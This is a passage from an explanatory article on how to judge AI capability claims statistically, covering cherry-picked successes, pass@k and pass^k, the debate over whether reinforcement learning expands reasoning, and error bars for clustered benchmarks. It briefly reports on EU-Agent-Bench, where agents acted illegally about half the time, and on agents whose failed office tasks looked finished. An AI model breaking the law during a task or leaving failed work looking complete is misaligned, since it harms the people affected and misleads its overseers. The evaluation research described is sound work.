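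Finally, the example includes only models that pass 90% of the time and models that guess, but a real model's success rate could be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose the tester starts by treating all rates as equally likely. One pass then raises the probability that the rate is at least 90% from 0.10 to only 0.19, but raises the probability that it is above 1% from 0.99 to 0.9999. A single pass is therefore good evidence that the model succeeds more than very rarely, but poor evidence that it succeeds reliably. Critics of the naive protocol care mainly about reliability, while one success can be enough for a security team that only wants to know whether an attack is feasible.

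A query is informative only if models with the capability and models without it would tend to get different results. In 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) says these results were uninformative because of bad luck with the problems. The five were no harder than problems that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If an older model would pass with probability 0.95 and a better one with probability 0.99, a pass raises the probability that a new model is better only from 0.5 to 0.51.

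### Successes shown without the failures

So far, we have assumed that the tester runs the model once and reports the result. But people often see a success because somebody chose to show it to them. *Cherry-picking* means showing the best results and leaving out the rest.

Suppose a developer tries a model on n questions and shows the public only one pass, without mentioning the other attempts. The public learns only that at least one attempt succeeded. A model without the ability passes at least once with probability 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ, which replaces g in Bayes' rule. Likewise, 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ replaces s. If the prior probability is again 0.5 and able models pass 90% of the time, the probability that the model has the ability is as follows.

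| Attempts behind the displayed pass | Four options | Guessing works once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Real results can be as misleading as this. Li and colleagues tested a model on problems from the 2025 AIME exams before giving it training aimed at its weaknesses. It was right in only 0.05% of single attempts, and with 128 attempts at each problem, it was right at least once on 6.67% of the problems. The two exams that year had 30 problems in total, so these figures correspond to two right answers in 3,840 attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give about four right answers in that many attempts. Someone who saw only the two right answers might think the model could solve competition problems, although guessing would be enough to explain them.

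Hidden failures matter much less when a guess has almost no chance of being right. Even if Fable had failed on a million other problems, luck would still be an implausible explanation for the Jacobian counterexample. The failures would matter, however, for estimating how often the model solves such problems.

OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results show why the number of attempts matters. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That estimate covers only the ten successes, and a user who doesn't know in advance which problems the model can solve also has to pay for the failures. According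 to an unconfirmed rumour that theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated on the social network Mastodon, the company tried about 500 problems. If so, the success rate was about 2%.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had given the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number at about 4,000, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it was given, and solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others within days, too few to change these percentages much.

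The conditions that produced a pass also matter. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and Leech and colleagues give the average as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. One of the most striking results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, came from a different procedure. It is a real success, but it shouldn't count towards the success rate for one prompt and three hours.

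In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. The complaint about the failure rate is mistaken, because the number of problems gives at least a rough one. The complaint about the procedure is stronger. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't repeat most of the test. The missing details don't make the proofs less correct, and 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. The proof is all anyone needs to use a theorem, but predicting how the model will do on the next problem also requires knowing the conditions and the failures.

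A better way to avoid cherry-picking is to fix the list of problems in advance and publish every attempt. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) did this with First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors held back their own solutions until the attempts had been submitted. OpenAI believed at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It had also thought its proof of the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Ten problems are too few to give a precise success rate, but publishing every attempt let readers see the failures too.

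### From one solved problem to others of its kind

A correct solution is enough to show that a model solved a particular problem. Claiming that the model can solve problems of that kind is a prediction about other problems, and it depends on which problems count as the same kind. The Jacobian counterexample is an explicit formula that refutes a conjecture, a result in algebra, a solution to a famous open problem, and an answer to a question that mathematicians chose to ask. A model could be good at some of these kinds of problem and bad at others. The two-dimensional version of the conjecture was still open when Tao wrote, so this one success did not settle even the most closely related problem.

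The Jacobian result left open whether language models were good at much besides finding counterexamples. Answering that required a varied collection of results, not just more counterexamples. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results (21%), and most of the rest were general proofs. OpenAI's model is therefore good at more than finding counterexamples, but this doesn't show whether the same is true of Fable, which is a different model.

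Even a success rate from thousands of problems applies only to similar problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop could be due to harder problems rather than a worse model. Applying either rate to a new problem requires knowing how OpenAI chose the original ones.

Testers can define the kind of problem they are testing before they run the model. Epoch AI did so in 2026 with a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems from the large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom helped to sort the problems by importance, a judgement that Epoch AI calls highly subjective. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only about three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. One solution would show that a model had solved a hard problem. The share of all 68 problems that it solved would be evidence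 about its ability to solve important Erdős problems in general, but not about open problems that mathematicians choose in some other way.

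## Repeating the same query and counting successes

One pass shows that a model succeeds more than very rarely, but not how often it succeeds. To find that out, a tester has to give the model the same query several times and count the passes. If the attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, she can report three measures:

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

*Pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. A model that passes 90% of the time will almost certainly pass at least once in ten attempts, but will pass all ten only about 35% of the time.

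Pass@k and pass^k differ from pass@1 only when repeated attempts at the same query can give different answers. Under greedy decoding, nearly every attempt would give the same answer, so both measures would be close to pass@1. A tester who reports either one should therefore also report the temperature.

### Estimating the measures from a count

Nobody knows p in advance, so the tester runs the model n times and counts c successes. Her estimate of pass@1 is c/n. For the other two, she considers every way of picking k of the n attempts, and works out what share of the picks contain at least one success, or nothing but successes:

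pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a.

Suppose that a model passes five of six attempts, and the tester wants to estimate pass@4 and pass^4. There are 15 ways to pick four attempts from six. Every pick contains a success, because there is only one failure, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1.00. Five of the 15 picks contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33. The same six attempts also give an estimate of pass@1, which is 5/6, or 0.83.

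Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that putting c/n into the original formula for pass^k gives an estimate that is too high on average, because it in effect lets one successful attempt count several times. This simpler *plug-in* estimate would be (5/6)⁴, or 0.48, for pass^4. For example, if p is 0.5, the true value of pass^2 is 0.25. Two attempts produce two successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and none a quarter of the time. The plug-in estimates in these three cases are 1, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.375. The estimates from picking are 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.25.

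The estimates from picking are *unbiased*, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the test, but a single estimate can still be far off. The model might still fail four times in a row despite the 1.00 above, and even three successes in six attempts would have given the same estimate.

### What the average hides

A benchmark's score on any of these measures is the average over its queries. A model that always succeeds on half the queries and never on the rest has the same average pass@1 as a model that succeeds on every query half the time, but the two have different pass@4 and pass^4 scores.

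| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the tasks, never the others | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Solves every task half the time | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A reader can't work out the other columns from the average pass@1 alone, because the tester has to calculate pass@k or pass^k for each query before averaging.

Two real models come close to this contrast. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of the 507 office tasks in Thinkingbox, a benchmark they built. The tasks include refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking and giving an employee access to a program. In each attempt, the model talks to a customer or employee, played by another language model, and uses tools to change a database. An attempt passes only if the database ends up exactly as it should. A few tasks also have conditions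 on the model's final reply.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but Astra's results varied on far fewer tasks. Astra passed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time, and had mixed results on the other 129. Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time, failed 31 every time, and had mixed results on the other 408. Of the 18 models, Kimi-K3 ranks first on pass@20 and Astra eleventh. On the number of tasks passed every time, Astra ranks second and Kimi-K3 seventh.

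Li, Ko and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, using the plug-in estimate; the unbiased estimate is 13.4%. With 20 attempts per task and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed every time, so a task with 19 passes counts as 0. The plug-in estimate gives that task 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The researchers preferred the plug-in estimate because most weak models pass no task 20 times in a row, so the unbiased estimate hardly separates them. That is a fair reason to use the plug-in estimate to compare models, but 17.6% is probably too high as an estimate of how often Kimi-K3 would succeed 20 times in a row.

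Kimi-K3's high pass@20 is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. This is often hard to tell in office work. Among about 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% ended cleanly after the agent had used a tool that changes the database, so the job would have looked finished to an observer. A company that let an agent retry would also have to undo any changes the failed attempts had made.

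Success rates also drop in other professional work when an agent must pass every repeated attempt. In *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), agents fill in the spreadsheets that auditors use to check a company's accounts. The best model passed 69.2% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts on 44.4% of the tasks. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on software work such as writing tests and reorganising code. The best agent had a pass@1 of 43.5% and passed all three attempts on 29.2% of the tasks.

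These drops are steep, but they would be much steeper if every task were equally hard for the model. In that case, the auditing model would pass about 5% of tasks eight times in a row, and the software agent would pass about 8% three times in a row. Both are fairly dependable on some tasks and poor on others, so they are more like the first model in the table than the second.

### Humanity's First Exam

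Users also expect a model that answers a question correctly to answer similar ones correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of consistency together, on questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

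The benchmark has 136 families of four prompts, each made up of an original question and three variants. The variants require the same skill but change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, and the right answer may change too. The researchers tested 18 models without tools, giving each model six attempts at each of the 544 prompts. Their main measure, *family pass^4*, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it makes four attempts at each prompt in a family. They estimated it by multiplying the unbiased estimates of pass^4 for the four prompts.

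| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
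| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models have a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but their family pass^4 averages 85.8%. Small differences between models grow under the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on pass@1 and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Refusals account for 4.4 of those points, because the benchmark counts a refusal as a failure.

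A model can have a low family pass^4 because it lapses occasionally or because it always gets certain prompts wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures come mostly from prompts it always gets wrong. Its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, which can happen only if it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong on each prompt. If its failures were random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time, rather than the actual 92%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lapses much more often, and its pass@4 is 31 points above its pass^4 as a result. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and half from prompts with mixed results.

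Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions because they lack the underlying capability. Their main evidence is *family pass@4*, which is between 99.3% and 100% for the top 12 models. But a model gets credit for a family if even one of 16 attempts succeeds, on any of the four prompts. A model that could count the mugs in one picture and never in the other three would score 100%. Their better evidence is how failures were distributed within families. Depending on the model, in 61% to 85% of the families where a top-12 model failed at all, it had failures on only one prompt and passed the other three on all six attempts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt.

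So these models can generally count objects and read positions, but they fail repeatedly on particular pictures. Whether this refutes "the model can count objects in a picture" depends on how many pictures the claim covers. More reasoning can reduce the failures. Raising the reasoning setting of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%. Nearly all of the improvement was on text and symbols, and the score on the benchmark's vision tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

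None of these figures measures how often models fail at everyday easy questions, because the researchers selected questions that models had failed. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven had. Most of the 18 models in the final test came out later, so the questions were not selected for their failures, but they probably share weaknesses with the earlier models. There is also no human figure comparable to the 85.8%. People answered the original questions once each, without tools, and got 90.8% of those in the final benchmark right.

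### Whether pass@k marks the limit of what a model can do

Some researchers use pass@k with a large k to find the limit of a model's abilities. The best-known example is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), in which Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning with program-checked answers gives models new abilities. They compared models before this training, called base models, with the same models after it. They counted a problem as within a model's reach if any of k attempts solved it.

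The trained models did better when k was 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds, in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce, but adds no new ones and puts some old ones out of reach. By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, raised pass@k at every k, so they inferred that it adds abilities.

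An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each problem with probability 0.1, and training raises one probability to 0.9 but lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 0.10 to 0.45. But average pass@20 is 0.88 for the base model and can't exceed 0.50 for the trained model.

With a large k, a model can succeed by luck. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times at an AIME problem, which has 1,000 possible answers, would be right at least once with probability 0.64. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME problems, it had one for five of the six that they could judge. They also found the same crossing in programming,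 where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. These results are evidence that the base models were not only guessing, although the hand-checked samples are small.

A harder difficulty is that the limit depends on k, the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even a random program like UNIFORM would succeed. They reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. But the choice between 128 and 1,024 can settle the dispute. In the five-step example from Wang and colleagues, a model solves the whole problem with probability 0.0024 before training. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts is only about 27%, so a tester would usually conclude that the problem was beyond it. With 1,024 attempts, that chance rises to about 92%, and training that raised the model's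 success rate would seem only to have made an existing ability more reliable.

For the same reason, saying that the trained model's solutions "already exist" among the base model's possible outputs means little, because every text is a possible output. Yue and colleagues made the stronger claim that the base model would be quite likely to write what the trained model wrote. They supported it by measuring how well the base model predicted the trained model's answers, but only on two problems.

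#### Stricter ways of counting

One response is to count an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) calls this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual name for written reasoning. A language model judged each piece of reasoning several times. On five sets of mathematics problems, the base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, so its pass@k overstated how many problems it could properly solve. CoT-Pass@K can also overstate this at large k, because the judge can make mistakes. If the judge approves even 1% of flawed solutions, a model that produces hundreds of them with the right answer will probably get credit for at least one.

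Another response is to require a minimum success rate. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's attempts succeed. It also shows that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with most of the weight on low ones. In the limit of many attempts, the relation is

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. At k = 1, every success rate has equal weight. At k = 128, half of the weight is on success rates below 0.54%. Pass@128 is therefore mostly a measure of how many problems the model solves at least once in a few hundred attempts. Wang and colleagues' definition of a capability corresponds to Cover@0.125.

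Checking the reasoning removes lucky answers, but a model still gets full credit for one sound solution in a thousand attempts. Cover@τ removes all rare successes, whether lucky or sound, but still credits a model for using a shortcut that often works.

#### Later results

Later experiments give conflicting results on whether the trained models fall behind. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 in some combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in others, with a slight loss on average. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the result depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

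A fall in the average can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had not solved and found that some became solvable during training. This evidence needs a control, because the base model might also have solved some of them in a fresh batch of attempts. A problem that it solves once in 500 attempts on average will go unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment from the same paper, training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

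The most careful test of the crossing is in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026). Yang required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead of its base model at some k and behind at a larger one, using the same problems for both. Of nine publicly available trained models, tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard. It met it narrowly, and no longer did once Yang corrected for the number of comparisons. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The curves for all four visibly crossed, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance. Some of these tests had too few problems to detect a small loss, so they don't rule one out.

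The token limit affected whether the curves crossed. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of them before they reach a result. Yang tested one small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems with three limits. The curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with support at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut short 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the trained model's.

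Yang then used the highest limit on 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell slightly behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts. DeepScaleR, for example, was 7.6 percentage points ahead at one attempt and 2.0 points behind at 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. In a separate experiment, Yang trained four versions of one small model by reinforcement learning and measured them up to 4,096 attempts. All four fell behind at around 200 attempts and stayed behind.

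The whole loss at large k came from the 2% or 3% of problems in the benchmark on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. It still failed on most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model. On average, the training helped with hard problems. The base model solved two of the competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, another of the small models solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none.

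The evidence now supports only part of what Yue and colleagues claimed. Reinforcement learning can make a model stop solving problems that its base model sometimes solved, and much of its benefit comes from making the model solve more often the problems that the base model solved occasionally. On Thinkingbox, for example, Milletarì and Kundu found that it clearly raised the pass@1 of the model Qwen3.8-27B but hardly changed its pass@20. But the pass@k curves of the base and trained models don't always cross, and a crossing doesn't establish a limit on what training can do. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, pass@k describes repeated attempts by the present model, and neither predicts nor bounds how well the model could do after training.

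The rest of the disagreement is about what "can" means. If it requires reliability, then a model that improves from one success in 400 attempts to one in six has gained an ability, even if every correct solution was possible before.

### Choosing the measure that fits the claim

| Claim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| A single request will probably succeed | pass@1 |
| Someone who can recognise a success will get one within k attempts | pass@k |
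| The model will do this same task k times without a failure | pass^k |
| The model can do this share of the tasks with at least a given success rate | Cover@τ |
| The model can solve the problem by sound reasoning | CoT-Pass@K, with k small |
| Training has given the model a new ability | The whole curve of pass@k before and after training, on the same problems |

The last row needs the whole curve because pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes. In the second and third rows, k should fit the situation. A security team might set it to the number of attempts an attacker could make, and a bank might set it to the number of times an agent will carry out the same transfer each month.

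Pass^k is easy to misapply because it measures repeated success on one task, while most users give a model a series of different tasks. If a company draws four different tasks at random from Thinkingbox, the chance that an agent completes all four is roughly its pass@1 to the fourth power. That is about 12% for GPT-6 Astra and 11% for Kimi-K3, so Astra's greater consistency makes almost no difference. Consistency does make a difference if the company can choose which tasks to assign. By testing Astra beforehand, the company could find the 231 tasks that Astra passed every time, give it those, and leave the others to people. The same testing would have found only 68 such tasks for Kimi-K3.

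## Averaging over many queries and stating the uncertainty

A model's pass rate on a sample of queries is an estimate of its pass rate on all the queries the claim covers. Another sample would give a somewhat different result, so the estimate needs a margin of error. Most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed don't report one.

### Three sources of variation

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 school mathematics problems, then repeats the test with 100 new ones. The score can change because the new problems are harder or their wording suits the model less well, or because the model samples different tokens. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation from the choice of queries *data noise* and the variation from chance in the answers *prediction noise*.

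These sources add up in a simple way. If the tester draws n queries at random, words each one in W ways and collects K answers to each wording, the variance of the average score (its mean squared distance from the true value) is

σ_q²/n + σ_w²/(nW) + σ_a²/(nWK)

Here σ_q² is the variance between queries, σ_w² the variance between wordings of the same query, and σ_a² the variance between answers to the same wording. Adding queries reduces all three terms, while collecting more answers to each wording reduces only the last.

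The formula assumes that the tester draws the wordings at random too. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks rarely meet this condition. A typical benchmark has one wording per question, and the same few people write them all. If their style confuses a model, adding more of their questions won't average out the effect. Testing several rewordings of each question helps, but only if the rewordings resemble what people would naturally write, which nobody can fully check.

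### The margin of error for independent queries

The usual starting point is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats the queries in a benchmark as a random draw from a larger, unseen population. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the population's true pass rate. For a pass rate p on n independent queries with one answer each, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

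If a model passes 70 of 100 queries, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The 95% interval is therefore 70% plus or minus about 9 points, or 61% to 79%. Halving the margin requires four times as many queries.

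The 95% describes the method. If the tester repeated the whole test many times with fresh queries, about 95% of her intervals would contain the true pass rate. The share that actually contain it is the interval's *coverage*.

This method fails when there are few queries. If a model passes 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of tests with known pass rates between 0 and 1. With 100 queries, the 95% intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer queries they contained it even less often.

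They recommend two replacements. One is the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The other method is Bayesian. The tester starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely. After s passes and f failures, her probabilities for the true rate follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. The middle 95% of this distribution is a *credible interval*, which has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given that starting assumption. For 20 passes out of 20, both methods give a lower limit of about 84%. For 70 out of 100, the Wilson interval is 60% to 78%, which is close to Miller's. The correction matters mainly for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%, including the zero scores that people cite as evidence that a model lacks a capability.

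### Queries that share a source

Related queries can cause a much larger error. Suppose the 100 problems come from ten templates, each used ten times with different names and numbers. A model that can solve one version can probably solve most of the others, so the ten versions provide less information than ten unrelated problems.

The *design effect* measures this loss. If each template supplies m problems and the results within a template have correlation ρ, the variance is larger than for independent problems by a factor of

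1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten problems per template and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 5.5, which raises it from 9 points to about 21. The 100 problems give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and a score of 70% is compatible with a true rate from 49% to 91%.

A tester can also calculate the margin directly from the results, without first estimating a correlation. Suppose the passes on the ten templates are 10, 10, 10, 10, 8, 8, 8, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 70. She then calculates a *clustered standard error*:

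1. Subtract the average of 7 from each template's count, which gives 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, −4, −5 and −6.
2. Square these differences and add them up, which gives 116.
3. Take the square root, 10.8, and divide by the 100 problems.

The standard error is 10.8 points, and the margin is again about 21.

The *cluster bootstrap* reaches a similar result by simulation:

1. Draw ten templates at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and keep all ten results from each template drawn.
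2. Calculate the overall pass rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the simulated pass rates.

Jo and Wilson use the same procedure for rewordings, with each question as a cluster and its rewordings as the results inside it.

Both methods estimate how much templates differ using only the templates in the test, so their intervals are too narrow when the test has few templates. A partial remedy is to treat the ten template averages as ten data points and use Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples. This widens the margin in the example to about 26 points.

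#### How much clustering matters in real tests

The effect of clustering varies widely between benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how often AI agents break European law, using 600 requests expanded from 60 handwritten ones. It measures propensity, but the statistics are the same for a capability. GPT-4.1 acted legally 49.5% of the time. The interval was 45.7% to 53.2% when the researchers treated the requests as independent, and 40.2% to 58.8% when they allowed for clustering. If each cluster is one original request with its ten versions, the wider interval implies a correlation of about 0.57 between results for versions of the same request. The expansion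 also reduced quality. In the worst category, the researchers had to discard about 70% of the trials because the agents didn't use the necessary tool.

The clearest evidence that ignoring clusters produces wrong intervals comes from Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school problems built from templates, and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems. When the problems came from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The simple interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 54%. (It began above 95% because drawing 100 templates used up a large share of those available, which left less to chance than the formula assumes.)

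By comparison, the shortfall that Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 independent queries is minor, at 2.5 points of coverage. A tester who has time for only one correction should correct for the clusters.

In Qiu's experiment, the cluster bootstrap raised coverage only to 85% with ten templates. It did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Its coverage was 53% for 40 tasks from two projects and zero for 40 tasks from a single project, since every simulated sample was the same in that case.

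Qiu obtained better intervals by estimating the correlation within templates from a pilot on 15 separate questions and their variants. The correlation was about 0.74, and widening the simple interval by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8, brought coverage back to 93%. The same correction reached only 76% coverage for pass@16, so it isn't safe for every measure. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical correlation within a project was below 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 drawn at random. A tester therefore can't use the correlation from one benchmark for another.

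### Hierarchical models

A *hierarchical model* estimates the overall pass rate, each template's own rate and the differences between templates together. In the version that Bowyer and colleagues tested, θ is the overall pass rate, and each template t has its own rate θ_t, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution. The number d describes how similar the templates are. Results within a template have correlation 1/(1 + d), so d = 1 gives the correlation of 0.5 in the example. The tester then proceeds as follows:

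1. Draw many pairs of θ and d from a starting distribution, or *prior*, that treats all values of θ as equally likely.
2. For each pair, calculate how probable the observed number of passes on every template would be.
3. Draw again from these pairs, in proportion to those probabilities.
4. Take the middle 95% of the values of θ as the interval.

The model also moves each template's estimate towards the overall rate. If θ is 0.7 and d is 1, a template with one pass in ten gets an estimate of (1 + 0.7)/(10 + 1), or 15%, instead of 10%. The adjustment is larger where there is less evidence. A template with only two problems, both passed, gets (2 + 0.7)/(2 + 1), or 90%, instead of 100%. This is useful for benchmarks with many small categories, such as FrontierMath, which has about 300 research-level problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three.

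In the simulations, this was the only method with the right coverage for clustered queries at every sample size. But Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model that the method assumes, which gave it an advantage. When they used data that didn't match the prior, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation. With only two or three templates, the prior still strongly influences the intervals, and a pilot like Qiu's is a better source of information.

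Hierarchical models can also include other sources of variation. *Skewed Score* (2025) uses them to estimate differences between graders, such as a language model's bias towards long answers, along with the performance of the model being graded. Statisticians still disagree about Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) mostly avoids them, but argues that whether to use them matters much less than the common practice of reporting no uncertainty.

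### Comparing two models on the same queries

Suppose that model A passes 70 of 100 queries and model B passes 62 of the same 100. If the tester has only these totals, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 6.7 points. The difference is 8 points with a margin of error of 13, so B could easily be the better model.

A *paired comparison* uses the results on each query:

1. Subtract B's score from A's on every query. The difference is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if they get the same result.
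2. Average the differences.
3. Calculate the standard error of this average from the variance of the differences.

If both models pass 60 queries, only A passes ten, only B passes two, and both fail the other 28, the average difference is still 8 points, but the margin is now between 6 and 7 points, so the interval no longer includes zero. The margin shrinks because a hard query lowers both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. When queries share templates, the tester applies the clustered formula to the differences instead of the scores.

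The gain depends on how far the models agree about which queries are hard:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

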